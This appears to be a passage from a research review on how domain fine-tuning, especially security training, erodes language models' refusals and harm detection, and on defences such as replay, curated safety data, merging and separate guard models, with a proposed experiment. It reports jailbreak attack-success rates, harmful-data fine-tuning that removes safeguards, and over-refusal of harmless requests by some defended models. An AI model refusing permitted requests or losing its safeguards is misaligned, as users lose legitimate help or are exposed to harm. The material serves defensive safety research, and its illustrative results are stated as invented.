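The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that got a reply Llama-Guard-3-8B classified as unsafe, averaged over three test collections. The task score is the percentage of correct answers.

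| Method | Attack success: maths | Reviews | Code | Task score: maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4 | 94.5 | 18.9 |
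| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8 | 90.4 | 14.6 |

On all three of these harmless datasets, A-GEM was about as safe as DER and had a higher task score, so DER is not clearly the best method for them. EWC did much worse than the two-weight example suggests. It estimates the importance of each weight separately and only near the starting point, so it can misjudge the damage when many weights change together.

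The case for DER is stronger when the new data contain harmful examples. When harmful requests with compliant answers made up 10% of the data, attack success after ordinary fine-tuning was 76.7% for maths, 78.3% for reviews and 86.9% for code. The rates were 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% respectively with DER, and 16.6%, 15.0% and 6.8% with A-GEM. Lisa, an earlier defence, was about as safe as DER but scored slightly lower in maths and code. When harmful examples made up 30% of the maths data, attack success was 84.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8% with DER.

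These results are more relevant to sets like CyberLLMInstruct, in which many answers comply with malicious requests. They also show that a method can fail suddenly as the share of harmful data grows. LwF's attack success rate in maths rose from 2.7% with 10% harmful data to 55.6% with 20%. Its three published rates at 10% are identical to those with no harmful data, so one set may be a copying error.

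DER also reduced attack success after maths training in the other two model families, from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral 7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma 2B. Alssum and colleagues do not report results for reviews or code with those models.

DER needs relatively little old data. The stored set was 5% of the size of the new dataset, or 250 examples for maths, and reducing it to 50 examples raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%. The stored scores take more room than text because each position has one score for every token in the vocabulary. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 100-token refusal requires 3.2 million scores. A detector with a one-word verdict would need only the scores at one position per message.

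Over-refusal is the more serious drawback. After training on the partly harmful data, the DER models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The published comparison doesn't include the safety-trained models from before this training, so they may already have refused that often. The stored set contained only harmful requests, which could have made over-refusal worse, so a developer using DER to protect detection should store harmless messages too.

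The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of old data can preserve a behaviour during narrow training. It is only indirect evidence about detection during security training, because it measured refusal, as most of this research does, and none of the new data were about security.

### Choosing which safety examples to add

The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows the average attack success rate for Llama 3 8B with examples from two public safety collections.

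| Safety examples added | BeaverTails | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals only, balanced across types of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Adding randomly chosen examples from BeaverTails made the model far less safe than adding no safety examples. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy data. Choosing only refusals roughly halved attack success, so much of the harm seems to have come from examples that were not refusals.

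DataRx also uses only refusals, but ranks them by how much the model could learn from each one. It averages the model's activations over 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and separately over 100 paired with compliant answers. A request and its answer then get a refusal score, which works like the harmfulness measure that Zhao and colleagues used. The score is positive if the activations are closer to the refusal average than to the compliant average. DataRx scores each harmful request twice, once with the refusal in the safety collection and once with the model's own answer, and picks the requests where the refusal's score exceeds the model's by the most. If both score 0.3, the model has nothing to learn from the example. If the refusal scores 0.3 and the model's answer scores −0.2, the difference is 0.5 and the example ranks high.

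A simpler experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the principle. They gave every safety example the same one-sentence refusal, then compared training on requests the model already refused with training on requests it had answered unsafely. Training on the unsafely answered requests led to lower attack success in all three models.

For harm detection, a developer could similarly favour examples of scams that the model misses over those it already catches. But DataRx looks for weaknesses that exist before fine-tuning, whereas forgetting creates new ones. To find those, the developer would have to do a trial run of security training, then search for messages that the original model classified correctly and the security model does not. The developer needs to choose harmless examples with the same care, as with the balanced agent traces that Del Rosario proposed.

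DataRx did not always lower attack success. When Mistral 7B was trained on code, attack success was 84.3% with examples that DataRx chose from BeaverTails and 81.9% with no safety examples. Over-refusal generally rose as attack success fell. Task accuracy usually changed by no more than about two percentage points.

### What the trade-off theory assumes

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much safety or capability a model can lose under two training strategies. One adds safety data to the training, and the other keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the original model.

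When safety data are added, training minimises $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$, which is equivalent to replay. A developer who lacks the original safety data may use a substitute. Chen and colleagues show that the upper bound on how much safety the model loses shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and as the substitute's prompts and answers more closely resemble the original ones.

They also derive an upper limit on the capability gap $G_f$, which is how far the loss on the new task ends above its lowest possible value:

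$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts $x$ that can occur in both datasets. $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often the prompt occurs in the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how strongly the desired answers in the safety data, $\hat{\mu}$, conflict with those for the new task, $\mu_f$.

Suppose that a request for a sample phishing email makes up 10% of the safety data. Responses to it are refusals 90% of the time in the safety data and comply 90% of the time in the security data. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76. With 30% replay, $\lambda$ is 0.43, so the limit is 0.43 × 0.1 × 1.76 = 0.08. A request to label a romance scam would add nothing to the limit, because no such request occurs in the security data. On this theory, preserving detection of out-of-domain harms should reduce a security model's performance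 less than preserving its refusals to write malware.

The prediction depends on strong assumptions. Training must find the exact optimum, and probabilities must not get arbitrarily close to zero. A single setting of the weights must also give the ideal answer to every security prompt and every other safety prompt, which rules out the kind of interference that causes forgetting. In the two-weight example, no setting is ideal for both tasks, so 30% replay raises the new loss by 0.33 even if the tasks share no prompts. A large model has more freedom than one with two weights, but how close it comes to meeting this assumption has to be measured.

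When training limits how far the weights can move, safety falls by at most the allowed distance times the steepness of the safety loss function nearby. The theorems give only upper limits on losses, so they do not prove that a trade-off must occur.

Chen and colleagues used Orca, a general instruction dataset, as the "safety" data for Llama 2 7B, so their experiments don't test safety in the usual sense. They then fine-tuned the model on other instructions, reasoning problems or code. Code overlapped least with Orca and gave the smallest capability gap, as the theory predicts. Limiting the weights preserved the old behaviour but restricted learning of the new task more than adding data did.

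### Updating a detector without forgetting

Two studies of guard models measured harm detection itself before and after further training. They show that guard models can be updated without much forgetting, although neither study used a security corpus.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a detector from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. They trained it on about 19,000 short prompts labelled safe or unsafe, along with jailbreaks that taught it what unfamiliar input looks like. For each new prompt $x$, the system takes the model's internal representation $f(x)$ and measures its Mahalanobis distance from the average of each class:

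$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the training prompts spread around the averages. A difference counts for more in directions where the training prompts vary little. The system flags a prompt as unfamiliar if it is further from both classes than 99% of the training prompts are.

In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the system flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues then used LoRA to update a copy of the detector for each type of attack, one flagged prompt at a time. The median copy reached its best detection rate on held-out attacks of that type after two updates.

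They then retested each copy on the same 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. The median F1 was 85%, and it never changed by more than 0.4 points during the updates. Training all the weights instead gave an F1 of 80%. A detector that flagged all 954 prompts would also have an F1 of about 80%, if unsafe prompts count as the positive class. The fully trained version may have flagged nearly every prompt, since the updates used only attacks.

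The LoRA version's 85% also leaves the false positive rate uncertain. The detector could have caught 80% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones, or caught 95% and wrongly flagged 58%. The small change over time is better evidence that updating did little damage.

The method may be less suitable for romance scams. Many of the jailbreaks used ciphers, computer code or translations into Zulu, so they looked nothing like ordinary prompts. A romance scammer writes ordinary affectionate messages, which a distance measure might not flag as unfamiliar. Even if it did, someone would have to decide whether each flagged message was harmful before using it for training.

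Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, started with an already trained guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, which handles prompts and replies but does badly on records of AI agents' actions (agent traces). They took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and rewrote them as longer conversations and as agent traces, keeping the originals. They added two terms to the usual loss for safe and unsafe labels. The first pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats. The second penalises confidence that the other versions of the case do not support, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence.

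After training, the model's average F1 rose by 45.12 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules. On eight standard benchmarks of prompts and replies, its average F1 fell by 0.35 points, and no score changed by much more than one point.

However, the cases came from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which are also the sources of several of the eight benchmarks, so including the original prompts and replies was a form of replay. The result shows that a small detector can learn a new format without losing an old one when the training data include both, which is an easier test than security training on only the new material.

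### Merging weights

Merging is the easiest of these methods to try, because it needs only the original weights and no further training. The simplest version is a weighted average of the original and security models. In the two-weight example, giving the security model a share $a$ of the average produces the point $(a, a)$, with an old loss of $5.05a^2$ and a new loss of $(1-a)^2$. A ratio of three parts security model to one part original, as in the merged version of Primus, gives an old loss of 2.84 and a new loss of 0.06. Replay at 5% reaches the same new loss with an old loss of 2.20.

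The gap between averaging and replay widens when the old ability needs more protection. Lowering the old loss to 0.22 by averaging requires $a = 0.21$, which leaves a new loss of 0.62, almost twice the 0.33 that replay achieves. Averaging does worse because it undoes useful and harmful changes in equal proportion, while replay mainly limits the harmful ones.

MagMax is more selective. For each weight, it compares the safety-trained and fine-tuned models with the original base model and keeps the larger change, regardless of sign. If a weight had changed by −0.03 after safety training and +0.02 after fine-tuning, MagMax would keep −0.03. It then scales all the changes by a common factor. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, it was safer than ordinary fine-tuning, but less safe than DER and worse at code. As the two-weight example showed, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

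Merging made Primus more helpful in conversation, but its developers tested safety only after merging. Without any new training, a developer could test models merged at several ratios on scams and harmless messages to see whether merging also restores harm detection.

### Keeping a general detector beside the security model

A developer can also leave harm detection to a model that never receives security training. Security training then can't damage the detector, and the security model's instruction data and prompts no longer affect detection. Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard this way, as a filter in front of a toll-road company's customer-service assistant.

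In the invented example, the original model caught 80% of romance scams and the security model caught 30%. If the system flags a message whenever either model does, it catches at least 80% of romance scams, and 86% if the two models' errors are independent. False alarms can also increase. If each model wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, the system flags between 5% and 10% of them, or 9.75% if the errors are independent.

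Running a separate detector takes extra memory and time, although the detector can be much smaller than the model it protects. If all the security training used LoRA, the system can instead use a single copy of the original weights, with the LoRA adapter switched off to judge whether a message is harmful and on to answer a security question.

A separate detector preserves only the abilities it already has. The popular filters Gressel and colleagues tested caught none of the romance-baiting dialogues, so installing one would not have helped. The general model the company started from may be a better choice if it could recognise such scams.

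## An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers could test the claim directly by training copies of one model with and without security text, tuning them with and without examples of a particular harm, and comparing how well they detect that harm. Nobody appears to have published the full experiment, although several teams ran parts of it in 2026. The design below is a proposal, and all the illustrative results are invented.

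### Four arms and two instruction sets

The researchers divide copies of one open base model into four arms that differ only in the text used for further training.

| Arm | Continued pretraining | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No extra text | None | Shows what instruction tuning achieves by itself |
| Security text | 5bn tokens of security text | Shows the effect that the claim predicts |
| General text | 5bn tokens of general web text | Shows the effect of further training on any text |
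| Security text with replay | The same security text plus 2.1bn tokens of general text | Shows whether replay prevents the loss |

A chat model would be a worse starting point because further pretraining could undo part of its chat training, as it did with Li and Lee's model. That effect would be hard to distinguish from a loss of harm detection.

The replay text needs checking before use. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small chat models on medical, legal or financial data, with and without added conversations from a safety collection. In the two models that normally refused harmful requests, adding the conversations raised the share of such requests they did not refuse by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Most of the conversations contained helpful answers rather than refusals, which probably taught the models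 to comply.

Every arm then receives the same two versions of instruction tuning. If romance scams are the chosen harm, the "present" version includes 500 of them labelled harmful and 500 affectionate conversations labelled harmless. The "absent" version replaces all 1,000 with other labelled messages, half of them harmful, so the share of harmful messages stays the same. Removing only the scams would teach the model that affection is always safe, because all the remaining affectionate conversations would be labelled harmless.

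The harmless examples matter here, as they did for the web attacks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard model whose harmless training examples all contained words associated with harm, so it gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score near 1. That raised its threshold to 0.9995, and recall fell to 0.40.

### The effect

Let $R(a, h)$ be recall on romance scams in arm $a$, with $h$ recording whether the instruction data contained such scams. The effect is the fall in recall when the harm is absent minus the fall when it is present:

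$$E = \big[R(\text{none}, \text{absent}) - R(\text{security}, \text{absent})\big] - \big[R(\text{none}, \text{present}) - R(\text{security}, \text{present})\big].$$

| Romance scams in the instruction data | No extra text | Security text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Present | 92% | 91% | 1 point |

In this example $E$ is 25 − 1 = 24 points. Security text seriously damages harm detection, and instruction tuning repairs the damage only if the instruction data include examples of the harm, as the claim predicts.

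The general-text arm shows how much of the drop in recall comes from the security content. If its recall in the "absent" condition were 78%, further training of any kind would explain 2 of the 25 points lost. If it were 57%, further training would explain 23, and the subject of the text would hardly matter.

The researchers should report both falls in recall as well as $E$. If recall fell by 25 points in both conditions, $E$ would be zero even though the security model had become much worse. A small positive $E$ can also arise just from measuring in percentage points. A fall from 80% to 70% and one from 92% to 87% both divide the odds of detection by about 1.7, but they differ by 5 points, so $E$ is 5. In the main example, the odds fall by a factor of 3.3 without the harm and 1.1 with it, so the scale can't explain the difference.

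In the arm with no extra text, leaving the harm out of the instruction data also lowers recall by 12 points. Refusals may show a similar effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the other categories. The rarer categories may have been harder, however. The proposed design avoids this problem by testing the same harm both when it is in the instruction data and when it is left out.

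### Partial versions from 2026

Ovadia and colleagues compared two of the four arms. They instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base the same way with and without their security stage, and the average security score was 62.4 with it and 57.6 without it. They measured security skills, not harm detection.

*SALUTE* (2026) describes a similar comparison for military text, again starting from Qwen3-8B-Base. The average score on general tests was 63.95 for the base model, 62.96 after continued pretraining alone and 61.14 after instruction tuning alone. Instruction tuning again reduced general ability more than continued pretraining did.

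Lu, Tang and Cavallaro came closest to the full design in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026). They trained six branches of an early copy of OLMo 2 1B on 500 million tokens each. Two branches received web text, and the others received mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and values, or safety text containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. Every branch then received the same 100,000 instruction examples.

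After instruction tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. If harm detection behaves like refusal, and security text has no more effect than these six kinds of text, $E$ would be close to zero.

However, the branches differed after Lu and colleagues gave them another round of identical training, on an AI model's preferences between answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in one web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch. Testing models trained on security text straight after instruction tuning could miss an effect of that text, so the proposed experiment should test every arm again after another round of identical training.

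The order of the text also mattered. When a branch received both web text and safety text, refusal on one test fell by 2.6 points if the safety text came last and by 12.7 if it came first. Developers who use replay, and anyone who runs this experiment, should therefore spread the replayed text through the whole run.

The advantage of safety text also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the 500 million tokens followed 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion. The effect of a security corpus may similarly depend on how much text the base model was already trained on. The team did not train a branch on security text and measured only refusal, so the experiment does not test the claim.

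An earlier control run, in *Layer of Truth* (2025), gives some further reason to expect little damage. During continued pretraining on clean text, a model with 3 billion parameters kept stable scores on tests of truthfulness, harmlessness and helpfulness, but its score on everyday common sense fell by about 0.15 to 0.17.

### Messages and scores

All the models judge the same messages. The out-of-domain harms could include romance scams, threats and encouragement of self-harm. The researchers should also repeat the instruction tuning with a different harm left out, because one harm may be unusual, as path traversal was among the web attacks. Repeating the tuning requires no further pretraining.

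The experiment should score held-out attack families separately from harms such as romance scams. Security text describes most kinds of cyberattack, so training on it could improve detection of an attack family missing from the instruction data while making detection of romance scams worse. An average would hide both changes.

Each harmful message needs a harmless counterpart of similar length and wording. For a romance scam, this could be a message from someone's daughter asking for help with a hospital bill. Without these counterparts, a model could score well by flagging every request for money.

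To score a message, the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to "harmful" and "harmless" as its next word. They calculate AUROC from these scores. To measure recall, they set each model's threshold so that it flags 5% of a separate set of harmless messages. With 1,000 messages in that set, the false positive rate on new harmless messages would usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

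The experimenters should also check calibration, which is whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model gives 100 messages a 10% probability of being harmful and 40 of them are, the gap is 0.30. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over all levels of probability. For ModernBERT, Kisielewicz and colleagues measured an error of 0.01 on known attack families and 0.18 on held-out ones. A single figure for all the harms would partly hide such a failure on the held-out ones.

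Probes would show whether each arm's activations still contain information about the harm. Every model should then judge the messages again with a prompt that defines romance fraud and includes five scams and five harmless messages, all labelled. If lock-in has occurred, most of the 25-point gap between the security-text arm and the arm with no extra text would remain.

### How many messages

The number of scams needed in each arm to distinguish a recall of $p_1$ from a recall of $p_2$ is approximately

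$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of finding a difference that exists. For recalls of 80% and 70%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290.$$

The formula assumes that each arm judges different scams. If the arms judge the same scams, fewer are needed. For example, if 15% of scams are caught only by the model trained without security text and 5% only by the model trained with it, about 155 scams would be enough.

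$E$ combines four recalls, so uncertainty in each adds to the uncertainty in $E$. Detecting the 24-point effect in the example would take about 77 scams per condition. If security text lowered recall from 80% to 70% without the harm and left it at 92% with the harm, detecting the 10-point effect would take about 410 scams per condition.

### Several seeds and repeated evaluations

Adding messages does not reduce the variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this variation affects safety scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes over the data and repeated every run with five random seeds. With some additional runs, this gave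 150 saved models.

Each model then responded to 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and another language model judged whether it had fulfilled them. Fine-tuning clearly raised the share of fulfilled requests for both models and both datasets, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The largest difference between seeds was for Llama after four passes over Dolly, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

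Some of that spread came from the evaluation, because responses were sampled with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.7. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times, the results varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one case, a model responded to a request to insult Asian students by scolding the user, then produced racist insults when given the same prompt again.

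In the same study, fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions did much less damage than fine-tuning it on the original answers, so the content or format of the data probably mattered more than the mechanics of training. Comparing the security-text and general-text arms would test whether this is also true of continued pretraining.

The study measured compliance, so it can't show how much harm detection would vary between seeds. Other research suggests that the variation could be large, though. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points. They calculate the number of runs needed in each arm as

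$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, and the two $z$ values set the significance level and the power. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use 1.96 and 1.28, for 90% power, and get about 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points. At the 80% power used above, the second value is 0.84. If detection varied as much as those scores, a 10-point difference between two arms would then need four runs in each. Detecting an $E$ of 10 points doubles the result of the formula, to about six, which rounds up to seven runs.

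Running each of the three arms with extra text seven times would use about 120 billion tokens in total. The seeds should vary in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Each pretrained copy can go through both versions of instruction tuning, so some of the variation from pretraining would cancel out of $E$.

With only one seed, researchers can even get the ranking wrong. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defences against harmful fine-tuning. With the first seed, the first defence had a harmfulness score of 15.7 and the second 27.5, which favours the first. With two more seeds, the first defence scored 44.4 and 36.9, while the second scored 24.6 both times.

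Setting the temperature to zero does not make an evaluation exactly repeatable. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two temperature-zero evaluations of the same four models ranked them differently, and at most 1% of the responses were identical. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Reading the probabilities the model assigns to "harmful" and "harmless" avoids most of this noise, but any test that relies on full answers should be repeated.

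*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) recommends running its safety test ten times. In that test, a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9 points. The second figure is bound to be small because the ten-run score includes those nine runs.

### Rival explanations

A low recall on romance scams in the security-text arm could have five explanations, which predict different results.

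| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Never known | Recall and AUROC are low in every arm when the harm is absent, including the arm with no extra text |
| Shifted threshold | Recall and the false positive rate both fall at the old threshold, but AUROC and recall at a 5% false positive rate stay the same |
| Lost answer format | Fewer written answers contain a usable verdict, but the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" still separate the messages |
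| Learned compliance | The model refuses fewer harmful requests but still identifies them as harmful, with no more false alarms |
| Real loss | AUROC and recall at a 5% false positive rate fall in the security-text arm, and fall less or not at all in the general-text arm |

What a model learns about harm depends partly on its original pretraining. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding posts from the forum 4chan made probes for toxicity more accurate. A base model trained on heavily filtered data may therefore have little detection ability to lose. The researchers should measure that ability before paying for security training.

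A different seed alone can shift a model's preference between answers. On a logic test with three possible answers, one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models recognised 84.7% of true statements with one seed and 17.3% with another. With the second seed it answered "unknown" instead, while its recall on the other two classes did not change. A similar shift towards "harmless" would lower a detector's recall without any forgetting.

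A scoring rule can produce a false collapse if it doesn't recognize the format of a model's answers. In Paramkusham's experiment, Llama 3.2 1B was scored as failing to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training, but the correct figure was 10.2%. The scorer had searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model had written them with a curly one.

Models can also carry a format from their training into unrelated tasks. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some then answered safety questions with a single character, and an automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Scores based on probabilities can instead miss a real problem. In *InstructReplay* (2026), small models wrote much worse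 answers after learning new facts, but their MMLU scores, which came from probabilities, barely moved. The proposed experiment should therefore record both written answers and probabilities.

**Learned compliance.** *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses the same harmful requests to test several abilities. Sending a request directly tests whether the model refuses. Adding "Is this harmful?" tests detection, and asking the model to analyze why the request is harmful tests explanation. Researchers could run the same tests on security models and add harmless requests to measure false alarms.

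*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that training a coding model on general harmful requests with compliant answers made it more willing to write malicious code than training it on harmful code did, so compliance can spread well beyond the subject of the training data. The result also counts against the earlier suggestion, drawn from Hsiung and colleagues, that refusals would weaken most on subjects close to the new data.

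If the other explanations fail, the loss may be real, and probes can help show whether the information about the harm is gone or the model has stopped using it. More than one explanation can be true. A model might become worse at separating scams from harmless messages and also more reluctant to call anything harmful.

### Results that would refute the claim

The claim fails for the tested model if security text causes no meaningful fall in detection when the harm is absent from the instruction data. The researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as meaningful, for example 5 percentage points. A small test that finds no difference would not be enough to reject the claim. If recall is really 80% in both arms, showing that the difference is smaller than 5 points takes about 1,100 scams per arm, nearly four times as many as detecting a fall from 80% to 70%.

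If harm detection fell equally in the general-text arm, that would refute the idea that security content is responsible. Developers would then have reason to worry about continued pretraining on any subject.

The third link is wrong if recall falls equally whether or not the instruction data includes the harm, because instruction tuning would then fail to restore detection even of the harms it covers. It is also wrong if recall recovers fully in both conditions, because general instruction tuning would then be enough to restore detection, and developers would not need examples of every harm.

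If the security-text arm does as well with the few-example prompt as the arm that had no extra text, the model has no lock-in on that harm. The rest of the claim could still be true, because a user who doesn't think to mention romance fraud would still get the wrong answer.

If detection fell in the arm trained on security text alone but not in the replay arm, the claim would still hold for models trained without replay. Developers could then use replay to prevent the loss.

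A negative result from one base model would also leave open whether others are more fragile. Watts and colleagues found that the way developers pretrain a model affects how much it later forgets, so the experiment needs at least two base models with different training histories.
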